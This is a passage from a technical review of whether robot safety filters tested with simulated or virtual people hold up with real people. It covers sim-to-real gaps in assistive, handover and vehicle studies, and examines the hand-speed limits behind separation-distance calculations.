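The figures are close, but it is hard to say how much that proves. Thumm and colleagues mention only "the user" and don't state how many people took part. If 19.2 is a standard deviation from 30 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval around the 55.9% extends about 7 percentage points either way. With five trials, it would extend about 24.

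They also report no equivalence test. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two results are the same, because a small study will rarely find one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin set in advance. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a robot that washes and scratches people. Twelve participants rated two versions of the robot's simulated movements, and the test found that the ratings differed by less than the chosen margin of one point on a seven-point scale.

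The unfiltered baseline for SARA shield was simulated in both tests, since an unfiltered arm would have endangered the user. Both tests measured progress, so the match between them is not evidence about how often violations happen. A match in progress is plausible, because how much a filter slows the arm probably depends mostly on where the person's hands are, which the task largely determines. The number of near misses would depend much more on how people react.

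### Eight people in place of a simulated patient

Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020), in *Assistive VR Gym*, changed the person and kept the robot the same. They had trained programs for two simulated care robots, the PR2 and a smaller arm called the Jaco, to feed people, give them a drink, scratch an itch and wash an arm in bed. The simulated patient held one pose throughout each 20-second trial. Eight people aged 19 to 24 then took the patient's place, using a headset and hand controllers to move the simulated body. The robots and the physics stayed virtual, so faults in real motors or cameras can't explain the change in success:

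| Task | PR2, simulated people | PR2, real people | Jaco, simulated people | Jaco, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 32% | 0% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 48% | 0% |
| Washing | 13% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 46% | 16% |

The PR2 and Jaco robots tied in simulation. With real people, the PR2 succeeded in 16 of 32 trials and the Jaco in 5. All of the Jaco's successes were in feeding. The PR2 sometimes moved away from the person it was meant to wash, and the Jaco reached behind the wheelchair instead of scratching an arm.

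The simulation came close to the PR2's real average only because its errors roughly cancelled out. It underestimated the robot's performance in feeding and drinking and overestimated it in scratching and washing.

Erickson and colleagues traced the failures mainly to the simulated bodies. Every simulated man had the same height, as did every simulated woman, and their waist joints never varied. The researchers retrained the programs on bodies with torso heights that varied over a 20 cm range and waist joints that started up to 10 degrees either side of neutral. Average success with real people rose to 55% for the PR2 and 37% for the Jaco. The new programs scored about the same as the old ones with simulated people, so testing only in simulation would not have shown the improvement.

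Measurements of the participants support this explanation. Their torso heights differed significantly from those in the original simulation (p < 0.001) but not from those in the revised one (p = 0.29). The revised bodies were still not a close match, since their torsos ranged from 44 to 70 cm, while the participants' measured 51 to 58 cm. The participants also practised only with the new programs, which may have given those programs a small advantage.

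The pass mark did not capture all of the improvement. To pass the washing task, a robot had to wipe off at least 30% of the markers on the person's arm, and neither robot did so with either program. But the Jaco's average reward, which also reflects how close the washcloth gets, rose from −126 to −16. Similarly, a safety test that records only whether a violation occurred can miss progress or deterioration.

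### Partners who make way

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) also used a virtual robot but gave people more room to adapt. A four-legged robot and its partner tidied a simulated house by moving two objects to set places. Thirty people controlled the partner with a mouse and keyboard, and each did ten rounds alone and ten with each of two robot programs. One program had trained with a single simulated partner, and the other with three, of which one moved the first object, one moved the second and one moved both.

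The researchers used ten partners in the simulated test, and about two-thirds of them were new to any given program. The table gives speed relative to the partner working alone, so 200% would mean finishing in half the steps.

| Measure | One-partner program, simulated people | Three-partner program, simulated people | One-partner program, real people | Three-partner program, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
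| Success | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounds with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |
| Objects moved by the robot | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Speed | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |

The one-partner program tends to go for one object. If its simulated partner has the same habit, neither fetches the other object and the round fails. A real person sees which object the robot is going for and fetches the other one, or steps aside to let the robot pass.

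Puig and colleagues conclude that simulated partners can indicate how methods will rank with real people. Their results only partly support this. The three-partner program moved a larger share of the objects in both tests, and the confidence intervals with real people don't overlap. The one-partner program was faster in both tests, but its 78-step lead with real people was not significant (p = 0.053). In simulation, it led by only 4 points, while the results varied by 34 points for one program and 15 for the other. The three-partner program's 21-point lead in success in simulation disappeared with real people.

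Its lead also disappeared on collisions, the measure closest to what a filter test would count. Both programs had fewer collisions with real people than with simulated ones, and the real people could see the robot coming and make way. A collision rate measured with attentive people therefore partly reflects how well they avoid the robot, and it could rise when the same people are tired or looking elsewhere.

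### How much of the gap comes from the robot?

A real robot's motors and cameras, and the objects it handles, differ from the simulator's versions. These differences can be large even when no people are present. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five robot programs on a low-cost tabletop arm and on a simulated copy of it. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others. Each program ran unchanged on 45 matching layouts in both settings.

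All five programs scored 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real arm. The best fell from 84% to 64%, and another, GR00T N1.7, fell from 56% to 24%. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm pushed it out of place more easily.

A robot that does worse with real people than with simulated ones may therefore be suffering from its own hardware. Subtracting Hickok's 9 to 31 points from another robot's gap would not isolate the human part, because those figures belong to one arm and one simulator. A better method is to test the same system three times. Let S be the result with a simulated person and a simulated robot, V the result with a real person and a simulated robot, and R the result with a real person and a real robot. Then:

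S − R = (S − V) + (V − R)

S − V mostly reflects the human part of the gap, and V − R mostly reflects the robot part. The separation isn't perfect, because people may behave differently when the robot can hit them. *Assistive VR Gym* and *Habitat 3.0* measured S and V. The tests of SARA shield measured S and R, apart from the simulated baseline, so they can't show whether the human and robot errors cancelled out.

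Suppose that S is 70%, V is 80% because real people help the robot, and R is 68% because the robot's cameras are noisy. The total gap is only 2 points because the 10-point error in simulating the people and the 12-point error in simulating the robot nearly cancel out.

Something similar may have happened in a study of robots that hand objects to people. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) compared four handover methods, first with a simulated hand that never moved and then with 30 people, who received five objects by each method. The simulated average gave equal weight to objects that can be handed over in any orientation, such as bowls, and objects that should be handed over in a particular orientation, such as screwdrivers. The people received two bowl-type objects for every three screwdriver-type ones, so the middle column below reweights the simulated results to match.

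| Method | Simulated success, equal mix | Simulated success, participants' mix | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 67.5% | 73.3% |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 49.3% | 60.0% |

The same method performed best with both simulated and real people. Three methods did better with real people than with simulated ones, partly because a real receiver moves a hand to meet the object. Contact-Handover did worse and dropped from second place to last, though it finished only 5 handovers out of 150 behind Handover-VA. Zhang and colleagues blame sensor noise and camera calibration errors, which affect this method's predictions more.

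### Where simulated people go wrong

Part of the gap between simulated and real results comes from how people are simulated. A simulated person may have the wrong body, as in *Assistive VR Gym*, or fail to adapt to the robot over time, as in *Habitat 3.0*. Simulated people may also move differently from real ones in the moment or have different goals.

*GenPHRI* shows how much a single movement can matter. Wang and colleagues trained a robot entirely in simulation, with people who kept still, and then had it scratch the forearms of 12 participants. In simulation the robot reached 92% of the targets on the arm, whether or not the arm moved partway through. With real people it reached 79% when they kept still and 63% when they moved. (For washing, where nobody had to move, the figures were 86% in simulation and 80% with people.)

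Different scoring rules explain some of this gap. A simulated target counted if the tool passed within 2 cm of it, but a real one counted only if the tool touched it. These rules applied whether or not the arm moved, so they don't readily explain why movement lowered the robot's score by 16 points with real people but not at all in simulation. A more likely reason is that the simulated arm moved only 2 to 3 cm, which a robot could almost ignore with a 2 cm tolerance, whereas the real participants chose how far to move.

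A simulated operator has to reproduce both what a person is trying to do and how well they can do it. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) studies assistants that adjust an operator's commands, much as a filter does, but to improve precision. When the simulated operator imitated a small sample of real commands, an assistant called GD Expert raised the progress score for threading a nut onto a bolt from 0.03 to 0.34. With a simulated expert, it lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.28. A tester could conclude that this assistant helps a lot or hinders a lot, depending on which operator they simulated.

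The researchers trained their own assistant with an operator model that picks from recorded human commands. The assistant improved nut-threading success by up to 30% for real, experienced operators. The model assumes that people give the same kinds of commands with assistance as without it, but the researchers warn that users may develop new strategies once they have help.

Simulated partners also tend to be too alike, and some of the best evidence for this comes from fish. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) trained four programs to make a robotic guppy lead another fish to a series of places in a tank. They trained each program with a different simulated partner, then ran it with live guppies in 18 trials of 15 minutes. The robot was the same every time, so differences between the programs in the gap between simulated and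 live results come mainly from the partner models.

The researchers compared the number of goals reached in simulated trials and in trials with live fish. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of goals by which the simulated trials would have to change to match the live ones. It was 51.3 for a simulated fish that follows the robot, 34.9 and 29.9 for two that obey more elaborate rules, and 7.8 for a neural network trained on recordings of guppies. Better models can therefore close most of the gap. But the live fish varied more than any of the simulated ones, and none of the models reproduced their long periods without moving. If real people also vary more than simulated ones, a safety test that uses simulated people could miss the few unusual people who are most likely to get hurt.

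Some differences don't appear in success rates. In *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), eight people handed objects to a robot and guessed which of two programs was running. One program had trained on synthetic human hands and the other on recordings of real ones. The participants guessed correctly 60 times out of 80, where chance would give 40, and said the robot approached from slightly different directions with each program. The researchers took the results as a sign that the programs perform similarly. That may be true of the task, but a worker may respond differently to a robot that approaches from a different side.

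### Do rankings transfer when rates do not?

A common view is that simulated success rates are unreliable but that simulation still puts methods in the right order. Hickok draws this conclusion from *SO-101 Bench*, where all five programs kept their places. Some simple algebra shows when it should hold. Let S_A and S_B be the simulated scores of methods A and B, and let e_A and e_B be the amounts by which the simulation overstates them. Then:

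A's real lead over B = (S_A − S_B) − (e_A − e_B)

If a simulation overstates two methods' results by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct. The order reverses if the simulation overstates the leading method by more than the other, and the gap between the two errors is larger than the simulated lead. Contact-Handover led FC-Handover by 6.6 points in the original simulated average. The simulation overstated Contact-Handover by 9.5 points and understated FC-Handover by 3.7, a difference of 13.2 points, so Contact-Handover ended up 6.6 points behind.

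On Hickok's arm, the largest and smallest errors were 22 points apart. Three of the four gaps between adjacent programs in the ranking were smaller than that, so the order could have changed, but it stayed the same. Some gaps did change in size, such as the one between Galaxea 0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which Galaxea led by 11 points in simulation and by 29 on the real arm.

The error from using simulated people is likely to differ most between filters that treat people differently. Unrealistically predictable simulated people help a filter that predicts where a worker is heading more than they help one that only measures distance. Researchers often run these tests to compare such filters, so they need to check the ranking with real people.

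Agreement on which of two methods is better is also weak evidence, since a simulator that ranked them at random would be right half the time. With five methods, it would rank them all correctly one time in 120. *MobileH2R* (2025) compared two programs for taking objects from people, in tests with five participants and six objects. The new program succeeded in 24 of 30 simple handovers and the older one in 12. In harder handovers, where people might sit, go downstairs or act adversarially, the new program succeeded in 19 and the older one in 9. The new program had also done better in simulation. Its lead with real people is large, but the result covers only one pair of programs.

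*H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, tested more combinations of method and task. It scored the simulator's rankings by mean maximum rank violation. For each method, this measure looks at the other methods that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real success. It then averages these differences across methods. A perfect ranking scores 0, and *H2RBench* scored 0.06. But the researchers trained separate programs for the simulator and the real robot, so the result supports using simulation to compare training methods and does not show that a single trained program will perform similarly in both settings.

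A benchmark can also be useful for training without being accurate as a test. Liu and colleagues added simulated data from HRIBench to a small set of real demonstrations, and a robot's average success on three physical tasks rose from 10% to 43%. This improvement doesn't show whether a robot would score the same with real people as with simulated ones, or even whether it would still beat the same rivals.

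Several comparisons contradict the common view. With live guppies, the program that reached goals fastest in simulation came second, and the one that was slowest in simulation came third. *Assistive VR Gym* scored the old and new programs about equally, missing real differences between them. Even a simulator that has ranked programs correctly may not do so elsewhere. Hickok cites a re-test of SIMPLER, a widely used simulator for evaluating robot programs, in which its ranking agreed only weakly with new trials on real robots. In the SARA shield tests, the two filters' success figures changed by only 1.2 and 3.3 points, although figures of this kind supposedly don't transfer.

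A tester can check how far to trust a simulated ranking by running a few of the filters, chosen to treat people in different ways, with both simulated and real people. If the simulation's error varies by up to 10 points from one filter to another, a simulated lead of 25 points will probably hold, but a lead of 5 points may not. This check works for measures such as speed or task success, which a modest study can estimate. It is much harder for violations, because a good filter may produce none in the study with real people, and then there is no rate to compare with the simulated one.

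## What does a real person in a virtual or stand-in setting add?

Human-in-the-loop simulation and stand-in tests use a real person but make the hazard virtual or small. The person may sit at a screen, as in the racing study with 83 drivers, or wear a headset, as in *Assistive VR Gym*. Researchers can also put a real robot on an empty track and let a person steer a virtual vehicle at it, or replace the virtual vehicle with a small physical one.

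A real person in these tests behaves in ways that nobody programmed. But they are in no physical danger, which may change how they move near a robot. How much this matters depends on whether the test is meant to check the robot, the person's movements or the person's opinions.

### A full-size car and a careless driver

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) tested a safety filter on X1, a full-size automated car built at Stanford University. X1 and a second car start side by side and have to swap lanes within a short distance, like one driver joining a motorway while another leaves it. A person controls the second car and may swerve blindly into X1's path. Their 2019 paper, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, adds more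 trials and a closer comparison of controllers.

X1's task policy is a planner that predicts the other driver's behaviour and updates X1's intended path about three times a second. The filter uses the worst-case safety value V, here the gap in metres that X1 can guarantee to keep between the cars. The researchers compared three controllers:

- The tracking controller follows the planned path and has no filter.
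- The switching filter abandons the path when V drops to 5 cm, and takes the action that raises V fastest.
- The minimal-intervention filter acts at the same threshold but stays as close to the path as it can, using only actions that would stop V from falling further.

In the first round of tests, a person used a joystick to drive a virtual second car while X1 drove on a real track at about 8 m/s. X1's software received the virtual car's exact position. When the person cut in, the switching filter swerved well outside the lane, while the minimal-intervention filter swerved and braked only as much as needed. To compare the controllers directly, the researchers simulated all three in recorded encounters, starting from the moment V reached 5 cm. The tracking controller did not react to the intrusion.

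The 2019 paper also compares the controllers over an unstated number of trials with X1. The safety score reflects how far and for how long V was below zero. The efficiency score is one minus the car's average acceleration as a fraction of gravity, so a car that averages 0.3 g scores 0.7. The switching filter was the safest but the least comfortable, with heavy braking and sharp turns. The minimal-intervention filter was almost as safe as the switching filter and almost as efficient as the tracking controller. The tracking controller's safety scores were lower and varied more because they depended on what the other driver did.

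### A guarantee that failed without a crash

In theory, both filters keep V above zero, but it dipped below zero with both. In one encounter, V fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At −0.3, the worst possible driver could have made the cars overlap by 30 cm even if X1 had responded perfectly. The real drivers were careless rather than perfectly hostile, and X1 avoided a collision.

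Leung and colleagues blame a mismatch between X1 and the model behind V, which assumed that X1 could change its steering angle instantly. Turning the steering from one extreme to the other takes about two seconds according to the 2019 paper, or one second according to the 2018 paper. At the 2019 figure, going from straight ahead to full lock would take about one second, in which a car at 8 m/s travels 8 m. The coarse grid on which the researchers computed V may have added to the error.

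A larger safety buffer would not have solved the problem. To give the steering time to catch up, the filter would have had to act when V was still above 0.5. But V is only about 0.5 when the two cars drive normally side by side, so the filter would have pushed X1 out of its lane before anyone did anything wrong. The model was also too conservative, because in it the other car could change direction more abruptly than a real car can. Even with the 5 cm buffer, a driver could make X1 swerve by staying in lane but slightly off-centre.

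In the second round, the person drove a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car with a mast that X1's laser scanners could detect. X1 now had to estimate the other car's position, speed and acceleration from noisy measurements. The filter still worked in what the researchers call preliminary tests, and V again dipped briefly below zero.

The virtual car tested the filter with real steering, tyres and brakes, against a person who could respond to X1. The small car added the problem of perception, but it also halved the mean speed to about 4 m/s, close to the most that the car and its mast could manage in the track's crosswinds. Success with the small car therefore doesn't show that the filter can cope with noisy measurements at 8 m/s. Leung and colleagues planned to use two full-size cars next.

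The person at the joystick contributed less to the main finding than the real car did. V also dipped in simulation, and the researchers report that the simulation and track results agreed fairly well. Because the drivers could be reckless with a car that could not hurt them, their behaviour is not evidence of how often people cut in on a real road.

A virtual hazard lets dangerous side effects appear without anyone getting hurt. In some of the faster trials, the filter avoided the virtual car by swerving out of the lanes, which could be fatal beside a concrete barrier. Leung and colleagues then simulated a wall. When the filter treated the wall like another driver, waiting until the last moment to react, X1 braked almost to a stop. When the controller took account of the wall throughout its planned movement, X1 steered smoothly back onto the road. Newer facilities routinely mix real and virtual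 elements in this way. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines physical mobile robots with simulated traffic so that the robots can face safety-critical situations.

### Do people judge a simulated robot as they judge a real one?

X1's filter needed only a plausible opponent, but a test of whether people accept a filter needs participants to react to the simulated robot as they would to the real one. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, with 160 people in four groups of 40. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory, followed it around obstacles and then worked with it to inspect four pictures. Another did the same in a browser, using a keyboard to move a character around a copy of the room. The other two groups watched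 videos of the real and simulated sessions.

The table shows the significant differences between the real and simulated settings, with participants and video viewers combined. The effect size d, as reported by the researchers, is the difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | Real | Simulated | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence, following task (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.55 | 0.16 |
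| Robot's ability to read people, following task (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.56 | 0.41 |
| Robot's ability to read people, picture task (1–5) | 2.47 | 2.79 | 0.35 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.45 | 3.15 | 0.46 |
| Effort (1–7) | 2.51 | 3.18 | 0.42 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 1.68 | 2.21 | 0.38 |

In the picture task, people who took part rated the robot as more competent than people who only watched (5.56 against 5.20, d = 0.18). This was the one clear overall effect of taking part on how people saw the robot. Neither the setting nor taking part had a significant overall effect on discomfort, the rating closest to perceived safety.

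Some of these averages are misleading because they combine people who took part with people who only watched. In the following task, people who met the real robot rated its competence at 4.65, close to the simulated average. The average for the real setting is higher mainly because people who watched the robot on video rated it 5.05. For effort, people in the laboratory reported 1.98 and people using the keyboard reported 3.53, but the published averages imply about 2.8 for viewers of the simulation, slightly less than the 3.05 for viewers of the real robot. The extra effort therefore probably came from operating the simulation rather than from looking at it.

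Recruitment may also explain part of the gap, because the laboratory group attended in person while the other three took part online through a crowdsourcing service. Tsoi and colleagues suggest repeating the study with everyone in the laboratory. They relied on questionnaires, so they can't tell whether people moved differently around the two robots.

*Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich, 2024) reached a more encouraging conclusion. The researchers asked 29 people to build two structures out of blocks with a robot arm, either at a real bench or by dragging blocks with a mouse in a browser. In a pilot study, dragging was faster than lifting, which would have let people in the simulation do more of the work before the robot could. The researchers therefore added a "traffic light" that showed participants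 when they could take the next block, and adjusted its delay so that people worked at the same speed in both settings.

Hümmer and colleagues recorded the order in which each person placed the blocks, and grouped similar sequences by counting how many steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into another. The same strategies appeared in both settings. In the second task, 26 of the 29 participants built layer by layer. Strategies varied more in the first task. Six of the eight people who alternated between the two halves of the structure were in the simulation group, compared with four of the eleven who built the front half first. The researchers attribute this imbalance to chance and the small sample.

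They found no significant differences in perceived safety, workload or how much the robot blocked the view. The difference closest to significance was in discomfort with the way the robot moved (p = 0.07). They did not test for equivalence, because they knew of no sound way to set the margin.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the true difference were 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of Tsoi and colleagues' workload effects, a comparison of 29 people would have less than a 20% chance of detecting it, while one of 160 people would have about a 70% chance. The studies also measured different things. The order in which people stack blocks depends largely on the picture of the finished structure, which was the same in both settings, while ratings of effort also reflect how awkward the controls are. Finally, the traffic light removed a difference in working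 speed that would otherwise have changed the results.

A simulation can therefore be useful for learning which block a worker will reach for next but a poor guide to how tiring the job is. Neither study shows whether simulated workers keep the same distance from the arm, and a separation filter responds to that distance.

### The same answers from people who behave differently

Hümmer and colleagues also argue that behaviour is unlikely to change without a measurable change in perceived safety, workload or obstruction. Other experiments give reasons to doubt this. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) had 30 people follow a robot guide around an art gallery in real life, in a headset or on a screen. Average trust scores were 84, 79 and 82 out of 100 respectively, and did not differ significantly. But on the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74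 m from the real robot, 0.98 m from the robot in the headset and 1.98 m from the robot on the screen.

Participants who used the screen steered with a gamepad, and some found it difficult. Those who had never used one kept 2.24 m away on average, compared with 1.58 m for the others. The distance therefore seems to reflect skill with the controls as well as caution. By the fifth painting, the three groups no longer differed significantly. The trust result is weaker evidence than the distance result because the researchers put the trust test's statistical power at only 15.5%.

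This matters for a filter test because distance determines when many filters intervene. The filter in the worktable example brakes when a hand is 57 cm away, so it would rarely brake for someone who stays 2 m away. A short screen-based test could make such a filter look less disruptive than it is, even if the participants' trust scores were accurate. Letting people practise first would reduce this error.

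*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Getachew and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Dallas in which 28 people worked with patrolling robots to protect computer servers in two buildings, either on a real campus or in an on-screen copy of it. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, trust or awareness of the situation. But people on the real campus tended to wait in a monitoring room, while people at the screen more often patrolled. Participants on campus compared the robots to "pagers" and "glorified security cameras", while those at the screen often described them as assistants.

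The researchers who sorted these comments knew which setting each participant had been in, so their expectations may have influenced the contrast. If the contrast is real, an hour on the screen would contain more chances for a violation than an hour on campus, because someone who patrols probably passes the robots more often than someone who waits in a room. Similar task scores would not reveal this difference.

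A virtual setting can also change people's behaviour and opinions together. *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics Between Virtual Reality and the Real World* (Li, van Almkerk and colleagues, 2019) found that people preferred different distances from a real robot and its virtual copy, and felt more discomfort with the copy. According to Dallas and colleagues, the participants let the real robot come closer. Li and colleagues suggest that the discomfort could explain the difference in distance, and recommend checking how people perceive a virtual robot before studying how they interact with it. But *Human-Robot Proxemics*, a related project that gave participants a virtual body, found similar distances in the headset and in a real room.

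Differences in equipment can look like differences in how people behave. *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024) compares the distances at which people stopped an approaching robot, either virtual or physical. The virtual robot stopped almost immediately when they touched a screen, but the physical one took a second to respond to a gesture. At 0.3 m/s, for example, a robot would travel another 30 cm in that second, so people would appear to tolerate the physical robot at closer range than the virtual one.

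### When nothing can hurt

Virtual tests lack the fear of injury. *Point of View* (2026), a headset study of robots among pedestrians, acknowledges that a real robot's sound, physical presence and apparent risk might strengthen people's responses. Headsets can provoke other fears. *Gauging the Competition* (2025) cites evidence that a virtual audience makes people with a fear of public speaking as anxious as a real one. A person in a headset may still feel judged, but they know that a virtual robot arm can't injure them.

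A real robot may also alarm people more. In *Lessons From A Small-Scale Robot Joining Experiment in VR* (Higgins, Barron and colleagues, 2023), five people built an electrical circuit with a virtual arm and six with a real one. The same code controlled both arms, but the real depth camera gave noisy images, so the real arm moved less smoothly. Average comfort ratings did not differ significantly, although with 11 people only a very large difference would have shown up. At one point, the real arm moved unexpectedly towards a participant, who worried that it might poke them with the wires it was holding. A virtual test with perfect sensors would not have produced that movement, so it could not have recorded the participant's reaction.

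Studies of road crossing have found mixed evidence on whether people take more risks in virtual reality, where a mistake can't injure them. *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, a review, describes one study in which pedestrians accepted similar gaps between cars in a headset and on a real street, but waited longer in the headset. Another found riskier crossing in virtual reality. A tester therefore can't correct a virtual result by assuming that people would always be more careful in reality.

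Researchers also run some of these tests because participants are not in danger. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, another review, describes a headset study in which people worked beside robots moving at 750 or 1,400 mm/s, sometimes erratically. The faster speed is more than five times the 250 mm/s that Huck and colleagues treat as a typical threshold for danger. In *A Virtual Sandbox Approach to Studying the Effect of Augmented Communication*, Arntz, Eimler and Hoppe (2021) could count both collisions and goods produced while people worked with a virtual arm. Such a study can compare two ways of warning people about the robot's movements, but its collision rate comes from people who face no harm from being hit.

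Without touch, a virtual test changes the task and limits what participants can report. In Higgins and colleagues' simulation, pressing a button picked up the nearest object within 7.5 cm, so participants didn't have to grip anything accurately. People also can't say whether a bump was painful if they never felt it, so most headset tests can't be used to judge contact under power and force limiting. *PREDICTOR* restores some of the sense of touch by pairing a headset with a physical robot that the person holds. Its evaluation compared this set-up with the real task it imitates, and participants wore the same headset and saw the same virtual scene in both. This isolates how the task feels to the hands, but it doesn't show whether people would behave the same way without the headset.

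Headsets also narrow the view. The one in *Adolescent road safety*, a study of young pedestrians, covered 98 degrees horizontally, about half of what people normally see. *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* adds that the image is sharper in the middle, so people have to turn their heads to see an object clearly, and that headsets convey less information about depth. Someone may therefore miss a virtual arm approaching from the side when they would have noticed a real one. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost part of their visual field, lists difficulty judging the speed of virtual cars as a limitation. These problems can cause collisions unrelated to carelessness or the filter.

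Walking speed in a virtual setting is a particular problem when the filter assumes a limit on how fast people move. *Point of View* set its virtual pedestrians' speed to 0.85 m/s, near the bottom of the normal range, to reduce motion sickness. Dallas and colleagues matched each on-screen character's speed to the participant's measured walking speed, yet several participants complained that it felt much too slow. *Enhancing collision prediction in older adults via perceptual training in virtual reality* avoids the problem by having people physically walk across a virtual road, and lets them speed up if a car is about to hit them.

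When software sets the speed, a test can't show whether people would exceed the filter's assumed limits. If a worker drags blocks with a mouse, there is no hand speed to compare with a limit of 1.6 m/s, and if a traffic light slows the worker down, the test can't show whether they would have rushed. A headset with tracked hand controllers can record people's real reaching speeds, but they are reaching for weightless objects beside a robot arm that can't hit them.

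## Do real people stay within the limits the filter assumes?

A filter's guarantee holds only while nobody moves faster than the assumed speed. A single recorded movement can prove that assumption wrong without causing a violation, just as X1's slow steering broke its model's assumption without causing a crash. If a worker's hand exceeds the assumed speed a hundred times while the robot's arm is working elsewhere, a tester who counts only violations will record a hundred safe reaches, although the guarantee applied to none of them.

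### How far a person gets before the robot stops

In speed and separation monitoring, the assumed human speed helps to set the protective separation distance, which is the gap the robot needs in order to stop before a person reaches it. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, calculate it as:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

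S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels while it reacts, and S_s is its stopping distance. The intrusion allowance C covers any part of the body that gets past the sensor before being detected. Z_d and Z_r are the errors in locating the person and the robot.

In their experiments, people and robot arms worked at the same table, and simulated springs in the control software pushed the arms away from nearby hands. The researchers assumed a top robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 s, a stopping time of 0.15 s and a top hand speed of 0.8 m/s, half the 1.6 m/s that many other systems use. The table shows the distance calculated for both hand speeds.

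| Component | Calculation | Hand at 0.8 m/s (cm) | Hand at 1.6 m/s (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human travel | hand speed × (0.08 + 0.15) | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| Robot travel during reaction | 0.3 × 0.08 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Robot stopping distance | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Intrusion allowance | assumed | 8 | 8 |
| Sensing errors | 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 35.05 | 53.45 |

Human travel makes up more than half of the total at 0.8 m/s and more than two-thirds at 1.6 m/s, so the result depends mostly on the assumed hand speed. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small, and did not base it on measurements of their participants. The assumed reaction time may also be too short. The camera updated the hand's position only every 0.1 s, which is longer than the assumed reaction time, and a hand moving at 0.8 m/s travels 8 cm between updates.

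The researchers then measured how long the robot spent within 35 cm of a hand. They tested five control settings, each in five trials of more than a minute with different participants. With the baseline springs, the robot spent an average of 4.6 s per trial within that distance. Stronger, longer-range springs cut this to 0.5 s, although they helped less with participants who moved quickly. The average closest approach ranged from 19.9 to 30.0 cm, depending on the setting.

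Some of this time may have been safe, because the 35 cm figure assumes a robot approaching at full speed, and an arm that is retreating or has stopped needs less room. But if the participants' hands could move at 1.6 m/s, the required distance was 53 cm, and the robot spent at least as long within that distance. A tester can therefore improve a compliance figure by assuming that people move more slowly.

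### Where 1.6 m/s comes from

*Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces the figure's use in the United States to experiments that Löbl published in 1935. Operators of metal-stamping presses started the machine with two levers, and Löbl wanted to know how far away the levers had to be so that nobody could reach into the press before it closed. He timed five men in 79 trials. The fastest reached 1.58 m/s, which he rounded up to 1.6.

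The limit is meant to apply to everyone, but it is based on tests of only five men. A sixth man similar to the others would have had a one in six chance of being the fastest. Even so, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, added the figure to its press rules in 1974. *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) reports that American standards bodies later adopted it for robots.

The international standard ISO 13855 also uses 1.6 m/s, but for walking. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, explains that the 2024 edition uses 2.0 m/s for arms and hands. If the distance calculated at that speed is more than 50 cm, designers may use 1.6 m/s instead, but the final distance must still be at least 50 cm. The arm in the table would need about 63 cm at 2.0 m/s, so the rule would allow the 53 cm figure but not 35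 cm.

Thumm and colleagues apply the 1.6 m/s limit from the 2010 edition to every part of the body. When a hand is close to the robot arm, this is less cautious than the 2.0 m/s in the current edition.

ISO describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, and ISO notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. A worker who trips towards the robot may therefore exceed the limit even if the designer followed the standard exactly.

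### How fast people reach

Garnett and colleagues tested the old 1.6 m/s limit with 60 students aged 19 to 30. Each student reached as fast as possible from a button to a target on a wooden mock-up of a press, while cameras tracked a marker on their fingertip. From a button at waist height, the 95th percentile speed was 1.51 m/s, so the limit would cover more than 95% of such people. From a button at shoulder height, it was 2.825 m/s, and the limit would cover fewer than 10%. The reach from the higher button is more direct and gravity helps it, while from the lower button the hand first has to move backwards.

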